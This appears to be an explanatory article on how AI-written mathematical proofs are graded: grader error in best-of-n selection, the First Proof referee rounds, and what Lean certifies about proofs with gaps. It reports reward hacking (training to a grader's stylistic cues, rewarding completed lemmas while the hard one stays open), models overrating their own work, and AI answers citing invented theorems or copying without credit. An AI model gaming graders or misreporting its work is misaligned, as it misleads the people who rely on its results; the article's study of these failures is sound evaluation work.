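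ProofGrader was too harsh about as often as it was too generous. It sometimes gave almost no points to a correct proof because the model had first tried and abandoned another approach. Human markers scored the final argument.

### Choosing the attempt with the highest score

Grading errors do more damage when someone uses the scores to pick the best of many attempts. A simple model shows why. Suppose that

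score = merit + grader error,

where merit and error are independent, and each has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The grader has no overall bias, and its scores have a correlation of 0.71 with merit. Now someone generates 1,000 attempts and keeps the one with the highest score.

1. Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have variance 2 and standard deviation √2, or about 1.41.
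2. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winning score is therefore about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6.
3. Merit and error have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of the winning score. The winner's merit is about 2.3, and the other 2.3 is grader error.

Selecting the top-scoring attempt still helps, because its merit of about 2.3 is far above average. But the best of the 1,000 attempts has a merit of about 3.24, and the grader usually won't give it the highest score. The selected attempt's score is also twice its merit, even though the grader is unbiased. A second grader with independent errors would give the same attempt about 2.3.

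More generally, if merit has standard deviation m and error has standard deviation e, the fraction of the winning score that reflects merit is m²/(m² + e²). A less accurate grader gives a higher winning score to an attempt with less merit. If e doubles to 2, for example, the winning score rises to about 7.2, but only a fifth of it, about 1.4, is merit.

Ma and colleagues measured the effect of using a grader to select proofs. They had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and experts marked all 464. Choosing the proof with the highest ProofGrader score gave an average expert score of 4.14 out of 7, fairly close to the 4.62 from always choosing the best proof. A grader that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect did much worse, at 2.48, partly because it couldn't rank proofs with the same label. ProofGrader did well, but it had a reference solution and a mark scheme, and only 16 proofs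 to choose from for each problem.

Real grading errors also may not be normally distributed. A grader may be roughly right about most attempts but give full marks to a few worthless ones. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, had GPT-5 judge 48 AI proofs of two hard olympiad problems. (This is a different Mahdavi, whose team was mostly at NVIDIA.) All 48 proofs had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven of them. Neither adding a reference solution nor taking a majority vote over five judgements fixed this.

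Accepting 7 of 48 wrong proofs is a serious problem when correct proofs are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attempts are correct and the grader accepts all 10. At the same error rate, it would also accept about 144 of the 990 wrong ones, so only about one in 15 accepted attempts would be correct. The result was similar but less extreme in Aletheia's run on the Erdős problems, where most of the answers its own checker passed were wrong.

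### Training on the grader's scores

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the high-scoring ones. If the grader gives an attempt undeserved points, training can teach the model to repeat whatever earned them, whereas when scores are used only to select the best attempt, the error affects only that choice. Learning to get high scores without doing what the scores are supposed to measure is called reward hacking.

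*QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model with 4 billion parameters that was trained first on proofs by a much larger model, then on olympiad-style problems, with GPT-OSS-20B grading the small model's proofs under AI-written marking schemes. The second stage raised its score on ProofBench from 33.3 to 44.9 percent, but its score on IMO-ProofBench hardly changed, going from 39.5 to 40.0 percent. Gemini 3 Pro graded these final tests, so the ProofBench gain is less likely to have come from exploiting weaknesses of GPT-OSS-20B, though the two graders could share some weaknesses.

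The team also had an experienced evaluator check a sample of proofs by hand for reward hacking, and the evaluator found no clear evidence of it. Gemini 3 Pro's grades were occasionally a little too generous, and one differed greatly from the evaluator's, on a long computational solution that the evaluator considered wrong. These results are encouraging, but they come from one person's review of a sample, and every training problem came with a mark scheme based on a known solution.

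The training method may also have helped. It compares each attempt with 15 others at the same problem, so a grader that adds 2 points to every score, like Grader A, doesn't affect the comparison. Only errors that differ between attempts matter. Qu and colleagues chose their grader for this reason, and a stricter prompt reduced such errors from 1.43 to 1.21 points. Under that prompt, an intermediate claim should get credit only if the attempt justifies it, which directly addresses the lemma problem. Adding a reference solution to the mark scheme made this grader slightly less accurate.

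The NVIDIA team trained the grader itself on about 3,000 proofs that humans had labelled correct or incorrect, with less encouraging results. On a separate set of competition proofs, training raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 23 to 54 percent. The team then tested the grader on solutions to short-answer problems, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Of the solutions it accepted, 60 percent had the right answer before training and 63 percent after, a difference within the noise. Training also made the grader much stricter, and it accepted only 17 percent of the solutions with right answers, down from 67 percent.

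Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the grader had mostly learned to recognise the style of a bad proof, such as missing justifications. On one set of human-labelled proofs, they tried a rule that ignores the mathematics, and it was right 65 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for GPT-4.1. The rule calls a proof incorrect if the problem contains the word "triangle". Otherwise, it calls the proof correct only if there is a line of three dashes. This works because AI systems often get geometry wrong, and because the models that wrote more of the correct proofs often separated sections with dashes. A model trained to score well with a grader that relies on such cues could learn to write in the right style without getting better at mathematics.

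### Attempts to fix the problem

Averaging several gradings of each attempt helps less when the same AI model does them all, because its errors aren't independent. In the simple model above, averaging five gradings with independent errors would raise the merit in the winning score from a half to five sixths. Ma and colleagues found that averaging five runs of o3 reduced the root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, from 1.27 to 1.17. Independent errors would have brought it down to about 0.57. Some of the remaining error may come from the expert marks, but o3 evidently makes many of the same mistakes every time.

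Another approach is to show the grader two attempts and ask which is better. Ma and colleagues found that scoring each proof separately with ProofGrader worked better than tournaments of such comparisons, while Mahdavi and colleagues at NVIDIA found that neither method was consistently better. The NVIDIA team then combined the two methods. On one olympiad problem, they generated 256 proofs, used a knockout tournament to reduce them to 16, and judged each remaining proof 32 times. This picked a correct proof half the time, while the simpler method they compared it with never did. The result comes from only one problem, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

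Ospanov and colleagues have the model write a defence of each mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rate how fair the defended marks are, concentrating on the most promising ones. With Gemini 3 Pro, this method reached a weighted kappa of 0.63, compared with 0.46 for a majority vote of 16 runs using ProofGrader's prompt. It made no difference with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where the majority vote already reached 0.66. The method needs a reference solution and a mark scheme, so it can't yet be used on open problems.

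Using a grader from a different model family than the one that wrote the attempt probably helps. In ProofBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated its own solutions by an average of 1.42 points but slightly underrated o3's. DeepSeek-R1 also overrated its own work, by 0.99 points, though o3 did not. Such overrating is a concern for any harness in which a model checks its own attempts.

The NVIDIA team concluded that humans still have to check the results for hard problems where correct proofs are rare. The simple model suggests that this can work well even if the experts read only the highest-scoring attempts, as long as they don't see the AI scores first. Their errors would then be largely independent of the grader's, so they could catch many of the attempts that the grader had mistakenly scored too high. They would still miss any good attempt that the grader had scored too low for them to see.

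## How expert referees judge AI proofs of research problems

First Proof is an unusually well-documented attempt to have human experts grade AI proofs of research mathematics. The mathematicians who run it give AI systems problems whose proofs are known but not yet published, so the systems can't have seen the proofs and the graders have a correct one to compare against. There have been three batches of ten problems so far, in February, June and October 2026, and the organisers changed the grading each time.

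### From a message board to four verdicts

For the first batch, Abouzaid and colleagues posted ten questions from their own research and gave everyone a week to solve them. Nobody graded the answers formally, but mathematicians discussed them on a message board. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, OpenAI's model seemed to get five right and Google DeepMind's Aletheia six, though experts disagreed about one of Aletheia's proofs. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said the models also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check and sometimes couldn't tell how much of the work the AI had done by itself.

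*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a second round in which the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited referees. Each contributor supplied a problem and a proof of at most eight pages, which another expert checked. Before the test, contributors also wrote a statement explaining what was new in the proof, how it worked and how hard it had been to find. Four systems then had 24 hours to solve all ten problems without human help. They were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, one from UCLA, one from Princeton, and ProofCouncil, from a team mainly at ETH Zurich. ProofCouncil produced no answer to one problem because of errors from OpenAI's servers, so there were 39 solutions to grade.

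The editors replaced the systems' names with animal names and sent each solution to two or three of 30 experts, who met at Harvard for two days. The experts gave the most weight to correctness and recommended one of four verdicts. The editors then settled on one verdict per solution:

| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any disagreements are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | There are a few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
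| Major revisions | The strategy may work, but fixing a flaw in it would take significant work | 3 |
| Reject | The strategy is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

The first two verdicts counted as a pass. ProofCouncil produced passing solutions to six problems, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to five each, and the Princeton harness, which had technical faults, to one. Seven problems received at least one passing solution, and the best verdict on two more was major revisions. All four systems failed outright on Problem 4, a question by Larry Guth of MIT about maps between four-dimensional boxes.

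### The repair test

Some referees asked the editors how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The editors answered that a solution with an error or gap needed minor revisions if the referee was confident that a mathematician who knows the area could fix it, and confident enough that nobody would need to review the fix. Otherwise, it needed major revisions.

This is a good test of whether a referee can stop reading. A referee who says yes is treating the problem as solved, which is a clearer decision than whether a gap is "small". But it is a poor measure of how much of a proof is missing. A proof can pass with a gap that would take twenty pages of familiar calculation to fill, and fail because of a much shorter one. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 5, on random processes, cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, meaning outside a negligible set of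 exceptions. This was described in the answer as the key point, and all three referees recommended rejection.

The referees sometimes estimated the size of a gap. The verdict on ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 10, on von Neumann algebras, was major revisions, but it is more informative to know that one referee thought an expert would need between two days and a week to repair the answer.

The minor revisions category also includes solutions with nothing missing. Under the editors' rules, a correct and comprehensible solution could not be rated lower than minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the referees' individual recommendations, and for 5 of the 12 solutions with minor revisions, no referee asked for a mathematical correction.

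The lowest verdict, rejection, is even less informative about partial progress. ProofCouncil's answer to Guth's problem stated that it had not proved the result. Its first half went beyond the existing literature and contained some of Guth's ideas, though not the most novel one. It then reduced the problem to a complicated inequality, with no argument for why the inequality should be true or easier to prove. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the result from a statement essentially equivalent to the problem. It attributed that statement to one of Guth's earlier papers, which contains no such statement. The referees rejected both answers, so readers would have to consult the referees' reports to learn that ProofCouncil's is far more useful to build on.

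The wording of the question matters too. The task in Problem 3 was to determine for which probabilities an inequality holds, and ProofCouncil passed with an answer that covered only some of them.

### Where the referees disagreed

In the recommendations that Jiang and colleagues list, the referees agreed on whether a solution should pass in 38 of 39 cases. Two entries are slightly more favourable than in the organisers' own account, but both versions are passes. The exception was the UCLA harness's answer to Problem 7, in topology, for which two referees recommended minor revisions and one recommended major. The editors chose minor because the arguments were correct, even though the referees agreed that the text fell below publication standards. The referees were all in one place and could ask each other mathematical questions, so their judgements may not have been fully independent.

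The referees agreed less about how bad the failures were. Only five failing solutions received any recommendation of major revisions, and for two of these at least one other referee recommended rejection. ProofCouncil produced both of those solutions, a partial answer to Guth's problem and an answer to Problem 8, which is about matroids (structures that generalise linear independence).

The answer to Problem 8 depended on a claim presented as already proved in the literature. One cited source proved only a special case, and another was irrelevant. The referees spent a long time trying to prove the claim themselves and concluded that it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. Two recommended major revisions and one recommended rejection, and the editors rejected the answer. The UCLA answer to the same problem had major gaps in two lemmas, but both of its referees recommended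 major revisions. It's hard to tell from the reports which answer was closer to a proof.

Referees can make the same recommendation but differ in how severely they judge a proof. All three referees recommended major revisions for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 10, but one placed it between major revisions and rejection. The answer gave no proof of its main technical result, and instead cited a paper without explaining how it applied. Another referee was more lenient because the rest of the strategy seemed coherent.

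In *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*, a Chinese news article, 王 (2026) reports that Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team described two kinds of failure. On some problems the AI never found a crucial idea that the human solution used, and on others it had the right approach but couldn't complete the details. Roughly, a referee would reject the first kind and ask for major revisions to the second. The matroid answer shows why referees can struggle to tell the two apart. Nobody knows whether a missing detail needs a new idea until someone has filled it in.

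### What a wrong answer should cost

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten answers in the second batch cost $117, or about $12 each. Thirty experts met for two days to read 39 solutions, which is about a day and a half of expert time per solution. The harnesses cost more to run, at $3,186 for ProofCouncil and $4,799 for the UCLA system. About 61 percent of ProofCouncil's spending went on the three problems where its answer failed, including $951 on Guth's problem. Even at those prices, when a system submits an answer to every problem, most of the burden of a bad answer falls on the referees.

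The third batch therefore introduced negative scores to encourage systems to submit nothing rather than a wrong answer (First Proof, 2026). According to Jiang and colleagues, the correctness scale runs from −1 to 1, a missing answer scores 0, and an average referee score of 0.5 or more counts as correct.

A simplified version shows when a system should stay silent. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −c, and a blank scores 0. If the system's chance of being right is p, the expected score from submitting is

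p − c(1 − p) = p(1 + c) − c.

This is above 0, and so better than a blank, only when

p > c/(1 + c).

Without a penalty, the system should always submit. If the penalty c is 1, it should submit when it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75 percent if c is 3 and 90 percent if c is 9, so test organisers can set the penalty according to how sure they want systems to be before submitting. If referees on First Proof's scale gave every wrong proof −1 and every right one 1, the threshold would be 50 percent. When referees also give scores in between, the system should submit whenever its expected score is above 0.

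Aletheia's run on the Erdős problems produced 63 correct answers and 137 wrong ones. Submitting them all would have scored −74 under this rule with a penalty of 1. The run would have broken even only with a penalty of 63/137, or about 0.46.

The threshold is useful only if a system can estimate its own chance of being right, and AI systems can accept far too many errors when they check their own work. Jiang and colleagues tested a version of their harness, Ansatz, in which the AI workers reviewed their own intermediate results. The workers rejected 3 of 831. A fresh AI verifier then examined 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20, or about 10 percent. The team didn't choose these 206 at random, so the true error rate could be quite different.

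### Three scores instead of one

The third batch tested five systems on problems that each had a known human proof of at most 12 pages. Thirty reviewers gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution (whether a solution credits the work it relies on). Under the second batch's rules, a correct proof that copied someone's ideas without credit could get the same verdict as an original proof with a small mistake.

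ProofCouncil got nine of the ten problems right and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got seven. MerLean, another academic harness, got four. Siege, Anthropic's harness for Claude Opus 5.5, left five problems blank and got three right. Humanize, which uses the open-weight model Kimi K3, answered all ten at a cost of about $2,000, and every answer had major errors.

GPT-6 Astra's run cost $36, compared with $1,888 for ProofCouncil, which uses GPT-6 Astra among its base models. ProofCouncil solved the three problems that GPT-6 Astra missed but failed one that GPT-6 Astra got right, so it solved two more problems overall for an extra $1,852. That may be cheap for a proof someone needs, but First Proof raises the concern that such costs could become a barrier to basic research.

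The solutions scored much higher on correctness than on citations or exposition, a difference that a single pass-or-fail mark would have hidden. Reviewers judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for exposition.

None of the three scores is designed to measure how much an incorrect attempt contributes. An average can also hide disagreement among referees. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.67 for correctness on a problem about geodesics (shortest paths on curved surfaces and spaces). Three referees could produce that average if each gave about 0.67, or if two gave 1 and one gave 0.

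On an open problem, penalising any attempt that falls short of a full solution would discourage nearly all attempts, including useful partial ones. It would be better to penalise attempts for claiming more than they prove. ProofCouncil's answer to Guth's problem could then receive some credit for the progress it described honestly, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's circular proof would lose points for claiming a theorem it hadn't proved. This would also give systems an incentive to flag doubtful steps.

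### The faults referees kept finding

Abouzaid and colleagues report that AI solutions tended to give routine parts in meticulous detail and pass over the hardest steps. The amount of detail in an AI proof is therefore a bad guide to where the difficulty lies. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to the matroid problem was readable, but it covered easy material at length and the crucial step in one vague paragraph. It relied on standard arguments that were not enough and cited several important works that didn't support the claim. The UCLA answer to Problem 9, which did pass, even explained that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1.

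The editors' summaries give enough information to sort the 19 rejected solutions by their main fault:

| Main fault | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Argued for a false answer | 3 |
| Proved something weaker or unrelated | 3 |
| Admitted to being incomplete | 5 |
| Supported a crucial claim with a citation that didn't establish it | 6 |
| Asserted a crucial claim without support | 1 |
| Stated false inequalities on the first page | 1 |

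Some solutions had several of these faults, so another reader might sort a few of them differently.

The citation errors took several forms. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented the theorem it attributed to Guth. On the random-process problem, it cited a real result in a stronger form than its source supports. The Princeton answer to Problem 10 contained a made-up definition and cited a paper written before anyone had defined the concept in the generality the problem needed.

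Missing citations are a different fault, because the mathematics may be correct. Richard Schwartz contributed Problem 2, a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that he had solved in a published article. ProofCouncil's answer followed parts of that article line by line and reused its labels, without citing it. The referees said a journal would probably reject a human submission for this, but the answer passed. Such copying also affects judgements of progress, because it can make an old idea look new.

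These faults suggest an order in which to read an AI proof:

1. Compare the claim with the problem. Check the definitions and whether the attempt proves something weaker, then try simple cases. A referee showed that two inequalities in the Princeton answer to Guth's problem were false by multiplying every length by the same number c. The left sides grew by a factor of c<sup>4</sup> and the right sides by c<sup>5</sup>, so the inequalities couldn't hold at every scale.
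2. Look for admissions that something is missing, especially near the beginning and end. The Princeton answer to Problem 9 first called itself partial, but later parts read as if it had solved the problem.
3. Find the step that the rest of the proof depends on. It may be a short paragraph between long calculations, or a claim that supposedly follows from "standard arguments".
4. Open the sources cited for that step. Check that the result exists, that it is as strong as the proof needs, and that its conditions apply.
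5. Read the proof of that step closely, then the remaining arguments and calculations. Litt's experience with the first batch was that models could bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation, so a reviewer who wants to accept the proof can't skip these.
6. Check attribution and exposition last, unless the text is too unclear to follow.

The first two steps alone would have identified most of the failures among the 19 rejected solutions, and the fourth would have caught another six. These steps are much less useful for confirming that a proof is correct, which still requires reading all of it. A reviewer looking for partial progress should continue the review after finding a fatal error, since ProofCouncil's progress on Guth's problem came before the step it couldn't prove.

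### When there is no human solution

Every problem in First Proof already had a human solution, which gave the referees a major advantage. Three of the rejected answers argued for a false conclusion, and the referees could see immediately that the conclusion was false because they knew the true one. On an open problem, a reviewer would have to find the mistake in the argument.

The contributors' statements also gave referees something like a short mark scheme. For the matroid problem, Sam Payne and Jidong Wang listed three steps: realise that the answer is yes, construct the required map, and verify that it works. They predicted that the third step would be the hardest for AI systems, and ProofCouncil's answer failed there. The referees could say that ProofCouncil's work on Guth's problem lacked the most novel idea because they knew what that idea was. The human proofs were short, so the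 referees also knew that a complete proof could fit in a few pages.

First Proof also tests only proofs, partly because its organisers have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can produce useful new concepts.

Success on these problems doesn't imply similar success on open ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 70 percent of the third batch but only 3 percent of the 68 open problems in the benchmark by Adamczewski and Bloom. The comparison is rough, because the open problems were selected partly for their difficulty and required a proof in Lean.

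The repair test is harder to apply to open problems, but errors in AI proofs of these problems are often fixable. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OSVerify, an AI system for refereeing papers, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints claiming progress on central open problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

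Another manuscript, an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture from 2022, passed an AI review before OSVerify found a major error in it. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found a different error that broke the proof again. First Proof's test is whether a referee would trust a competent mathematician's repair, but that trust shouldn't extend automatically to a repair by the system that made the mistake.

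## What a proof assistant can certify about an unfinished proof

A proof assistant checks a repaired proof from the beginning, exactly as it checked the old version, so it doesn't matter who made the repair. It can also check a proof that still has gaps and keep track of them. Lean, for example, shows precisely what an unfinished proof establishes, but it gives very little help in judging how much that is worth as partial progress.

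### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file keeps the statement of a theorem separate from its proof. People usually write the proof as a series of commands called tactics, such as "argue by induction on n". The tactics only generate a fully detailed proof, which a smaller program, the kernel, then checks against the rules of the logic. Nobody has to trust the tactics for this reason, as *From Solvers to Research* explains. Proofs can use any result in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

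Few people finish a formal proof in one sitting, so Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, for a missing proof. Here is Goldbach's conjecture with a placeholder:

```
import Mathlib

theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : 2 ≤ n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = 2 * n := by
  sorry
```

In words, for every whole number n from 2 upward, there are primes p and q that add up to 2n. Lean compiles this file with only a warning, and later theorems can use `goldbach` as if someone had proved it.

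This works because `sorry` relies on an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The axiom, `sorryAx`, can prove anything, true or false, as the Lean manual's chapter *Axioms* warns. Lean's editor puts a double check mark next to a theorem when the kernel accepts its proof, but the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* notes that the mark appears even if a lemma used in the proof contains `sorry`.

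The command `#print axioms` reveals such gaps by listing every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. An ordinary finished theorem depends on at most three standard axioms. If `sorryAx` is on the list, something is missing, and an unfamiliar name usually means that the author has added an assumption. However, `sorryAx` appears only once however many gaps there are, and the list doesn't show which statements are missing, so a reviewer has to find them in the code.

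### What a proof with gaps establishes

Suppose a theorem T depends on lemmas A and B, which both have `sorry` in place of a proof, and Lean accepts everything else. Lean has then verified the conditional result that A and B together imply T. Authors can make the conditions visible by writing A and B into the theorem as hypotheses, as with the estimate about primes in the Riemann proof, and the file then needs no `sorry`.

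If A is false, the conditional result is still true, but it is useless because a false statement implies everything. The manual's example assumes one false axiom and proves that 2 = 5. A placeholder can also stand in for a definition. If a file defines a quantity as `sorry`, theorems about that quantity have no settled meaning and should not be called even conditional results.

In a thread on the Lean community's discussion forum (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025), Jason Rute suggested, as a rule of thumb for Lean proofs of open problems, that each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. Rute would still consider accepting an axiom that stands for an important earlier theorem if that theorem is too hard to formalize. That exception seems right, since a gap that an established paper fills is much less serious than one nobody knows how to fill.

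The first kind of gap is becoming rarer. Hales notes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. If AI can fill in known arguments this quickly, a placeholder that remains after a serious attempt to fill it is more likely to mark something nobody can prove.

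### Nine lemmas out of ten

Large formalization projects usually start with a blueprint, which splits the theorem into definitions and lemmas and records which lemmas each proof uses. These dependencies form a graph with arrows leading from the basic lemmas to the theorem. The graph has no loops, since a loop would make the argument circular. People or AI agents can then work on separate lemmas, and a website can show which ones Lean has accepted.

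*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) describes a blueprint for a theorem whose original proof spans thousands of journal pages. AI agents worked from it, and the finished proof has 43.1 million lines. Counting completed lemmas is a reasonable way to measure progress on such a project because nearly every lemma already had a published proof, but the team found a problem in one published argument and had to take a different route.

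For an open problem, the same count can be meaningless. Call d a match for n if n − d and n + d are both prime. For example, 2 is a match for 15, because 13 and 17 are prime. A blueprint for Goldbach's conjecture might look like this:

| | Lemma | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every even number above 2 equals 2n for some n ≥ 2 | Checked |
| 2 | If d ≤ n, then (n − d) + (n + d) = 2n | Checked |
| 3 | If n has a match, then 2n is a sum of two primes | Checked |
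| 4 | If 2n is a sum of two primes, then n has a match | Checked |
| 5 | If n is prime, then 0 is a match for n | Checked |
| 6 | If n > 2 and d is a match for n, then one of them is even and the other is odd | Checked |
| 7 | If d > 0 is a match for n, then n and d have no common factor above 1 | Checked |
| 8 | No match for n is larger than n − 2 | Checked |
| 9 | Every n from 2 to 1,000 has a match | Checked |
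| 10 | Every n ≥ 2 has a match | `sorry` |

The project's website would report 90 percent completion, but lemma 10, the only one left to prove, is the "halfway between two primes" version of Goldbach's conjecture. Lemma 3 derives the conjecture from lemma 10, and lemma 4 derives lemma 10 from the conjecture, so Lean has certified that the remaining lemma is equivalent to the whole problem. It would also be easy to raise the score to 99 percent by adding 90 more facts like lemma 7.

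*The Conditional Architecture of the 26-Dimensional*, a 2026 amateur manuscript, describes a Lean-checked reduction of the Riemann hypothesis to one unproved step, "Conjecture A". A file can also have no placeholders because the hard steps have been left out. *Lean 4 Formalization of APO-RH Proven Results* (2026), a status page from the amateur APO Initiative, reports no uses of `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, but explains that the file excludes every result the project has only argued for or conjectured.

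A lemma equivalent to the original problem can still be useful. The estimate about primes in the successful Riemann proof would have failed the same test. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the hypothesis would keep a certain sum over primes, suitably scaled, within a fixed band, while the estimate only requires an upper bound on such sums. So the two are equivalent, at least in the simplest case. The estimate was useful because Alpöge and Claude found a way to prove it, which no one could have predicted from Lean's check of a file with a placeholder for that proof.

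### Measuring what is left

It makes more sense to score the open lemmas than the closed ones. One way is to estimate the chance that a given prover, with a fixed budget, could finish the proof. Suppose it has a 1 percent chance of proving a theorem directly. Someone then shows that the theorem follows from three lemmas, which the prover has a 60, 50 and 40 percent chance of proving within their shares of the budget. If these chances are independent, the chance of finishing is

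0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12,

or 12 percent, so the decomposition has made success twelve times as likely. In the Goldbach blueprint, lemma 10 is about as hard as the conjecture, so the chance hardly changes however many other lemmas are complete.

Nobody can estimate these chances well for a famous open problem, but a reviewer can check whether each open lemma is plausible, for instance by trying small cases and looking for a counterexample. This matters because a false lemma may be strong enough to make the rest of the proof easy, so a system that searches for easy completions is likely to find it. A Lean proof that the lemma is false rules out the whole route.

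It also helps if each lemma states all its conditions, so that another person or system can attempt it without reading the rest of the proof. Axiom's *AXLE*, a set of Lean tools, makes this easier by splitting theorems out of a larger file and replacing proofs with `sorry`. Checking lemmas separately can also expose errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) discusses earlier work in which an AI grader missed the same basic mistake in a whole family of proofs. The researchers on that earlier project dealt with the problem by extracting lemmas and checking them in a new context.

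These choices become more important when the score is a reward in a proof-search system. The safest rule rewards only a complete proof with no `sorry` and no extra axioms, but then a system learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Rewarding each completed lemma gives more feedback, but it teaches the system to put all the difficulty into one lemma and collect rewards for the others. A better compromise might be to reward a decomposition only if it lets a separate prover, with the same budget as before, finish a proof that it couldn't finish otherwise. That rule would give no reward to the Goldbach blueprint, or to an excellent decomposition that still leaves some lemmas beyond the prover's reach.

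### When a checked proof proves the wrong thing

The current edition of the Lean Language Reference warns that Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that the statement is the intended one. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. It is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which claims that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. The statement is false in Lean, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well formed.

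If a mistake in formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem makes the statement false, no one could prove it, but an AI system could disprove it and announce a counterexample to Fermat. Other mistakes make a conjecture too easy to prove. For a test in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, and all six proof checkers accepted its proof.

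The formal statement can also be correct but cover less than its paper. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results, and Buzzard reports that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed that Lean had checked the main result, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it had.

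Checking a statement can take much work when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups needs about 5,600 lines of definitions, and when Buzzard wrote the post, he had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that this statement is right is that Lean has accepted a proof of it.

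A proof assistant's acceptance of a proof is reasonable evidence that the definitions are correct if mathematicians already believed the theorem, because a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false. The evidence is much weaker for an open problem, where a surprisingly easy proof should make a reviewer suspicious of the statement. Reviewers can reduce the risk of a misstated problem by using definitions that experts have already vetted, fixing the statement before looking at any proof, and testing new definitions on familiar examples.

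A tool called comparator then checks that the theorem in the submitted code matches the trusted statement exactly. The Lean Language Reference treats unreviewed AI proofs as potentially malicious and recommends always checking them with comparator.

Even when the formal statement is correct, a Lean proof may follow a different argument from the written proof that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's result on fluid flow. Lean has checked a proof of the theorem, so the theorem doesn't depend on the written version, but someone studying that version may be learning an argument that nobody has checked. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithfully translating mathematical text is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result covers all possible texts, so an expert can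 still translate a particular paper correctly.

### The Riemann hypothesis certificate

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much a certificate can do. Alpöge released it on November 20, 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean without a human-readable paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, so ordinary refereeing was out of the question. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof by answering four questions that Buzzard had published eight days before the release:

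1. Is the formal statement correct? It was already in Mathlib, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it well over a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people reported that it did. This can take serious hardware: Buzzard's own computer had run out of memory on Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic had to lend Buzzard access to a machine with 96 processor cores.
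3. Does the code prove that statement? Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel accepted it, as did several independent checkers in different programming languages. Two of the checkers come with their own formal proofs, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

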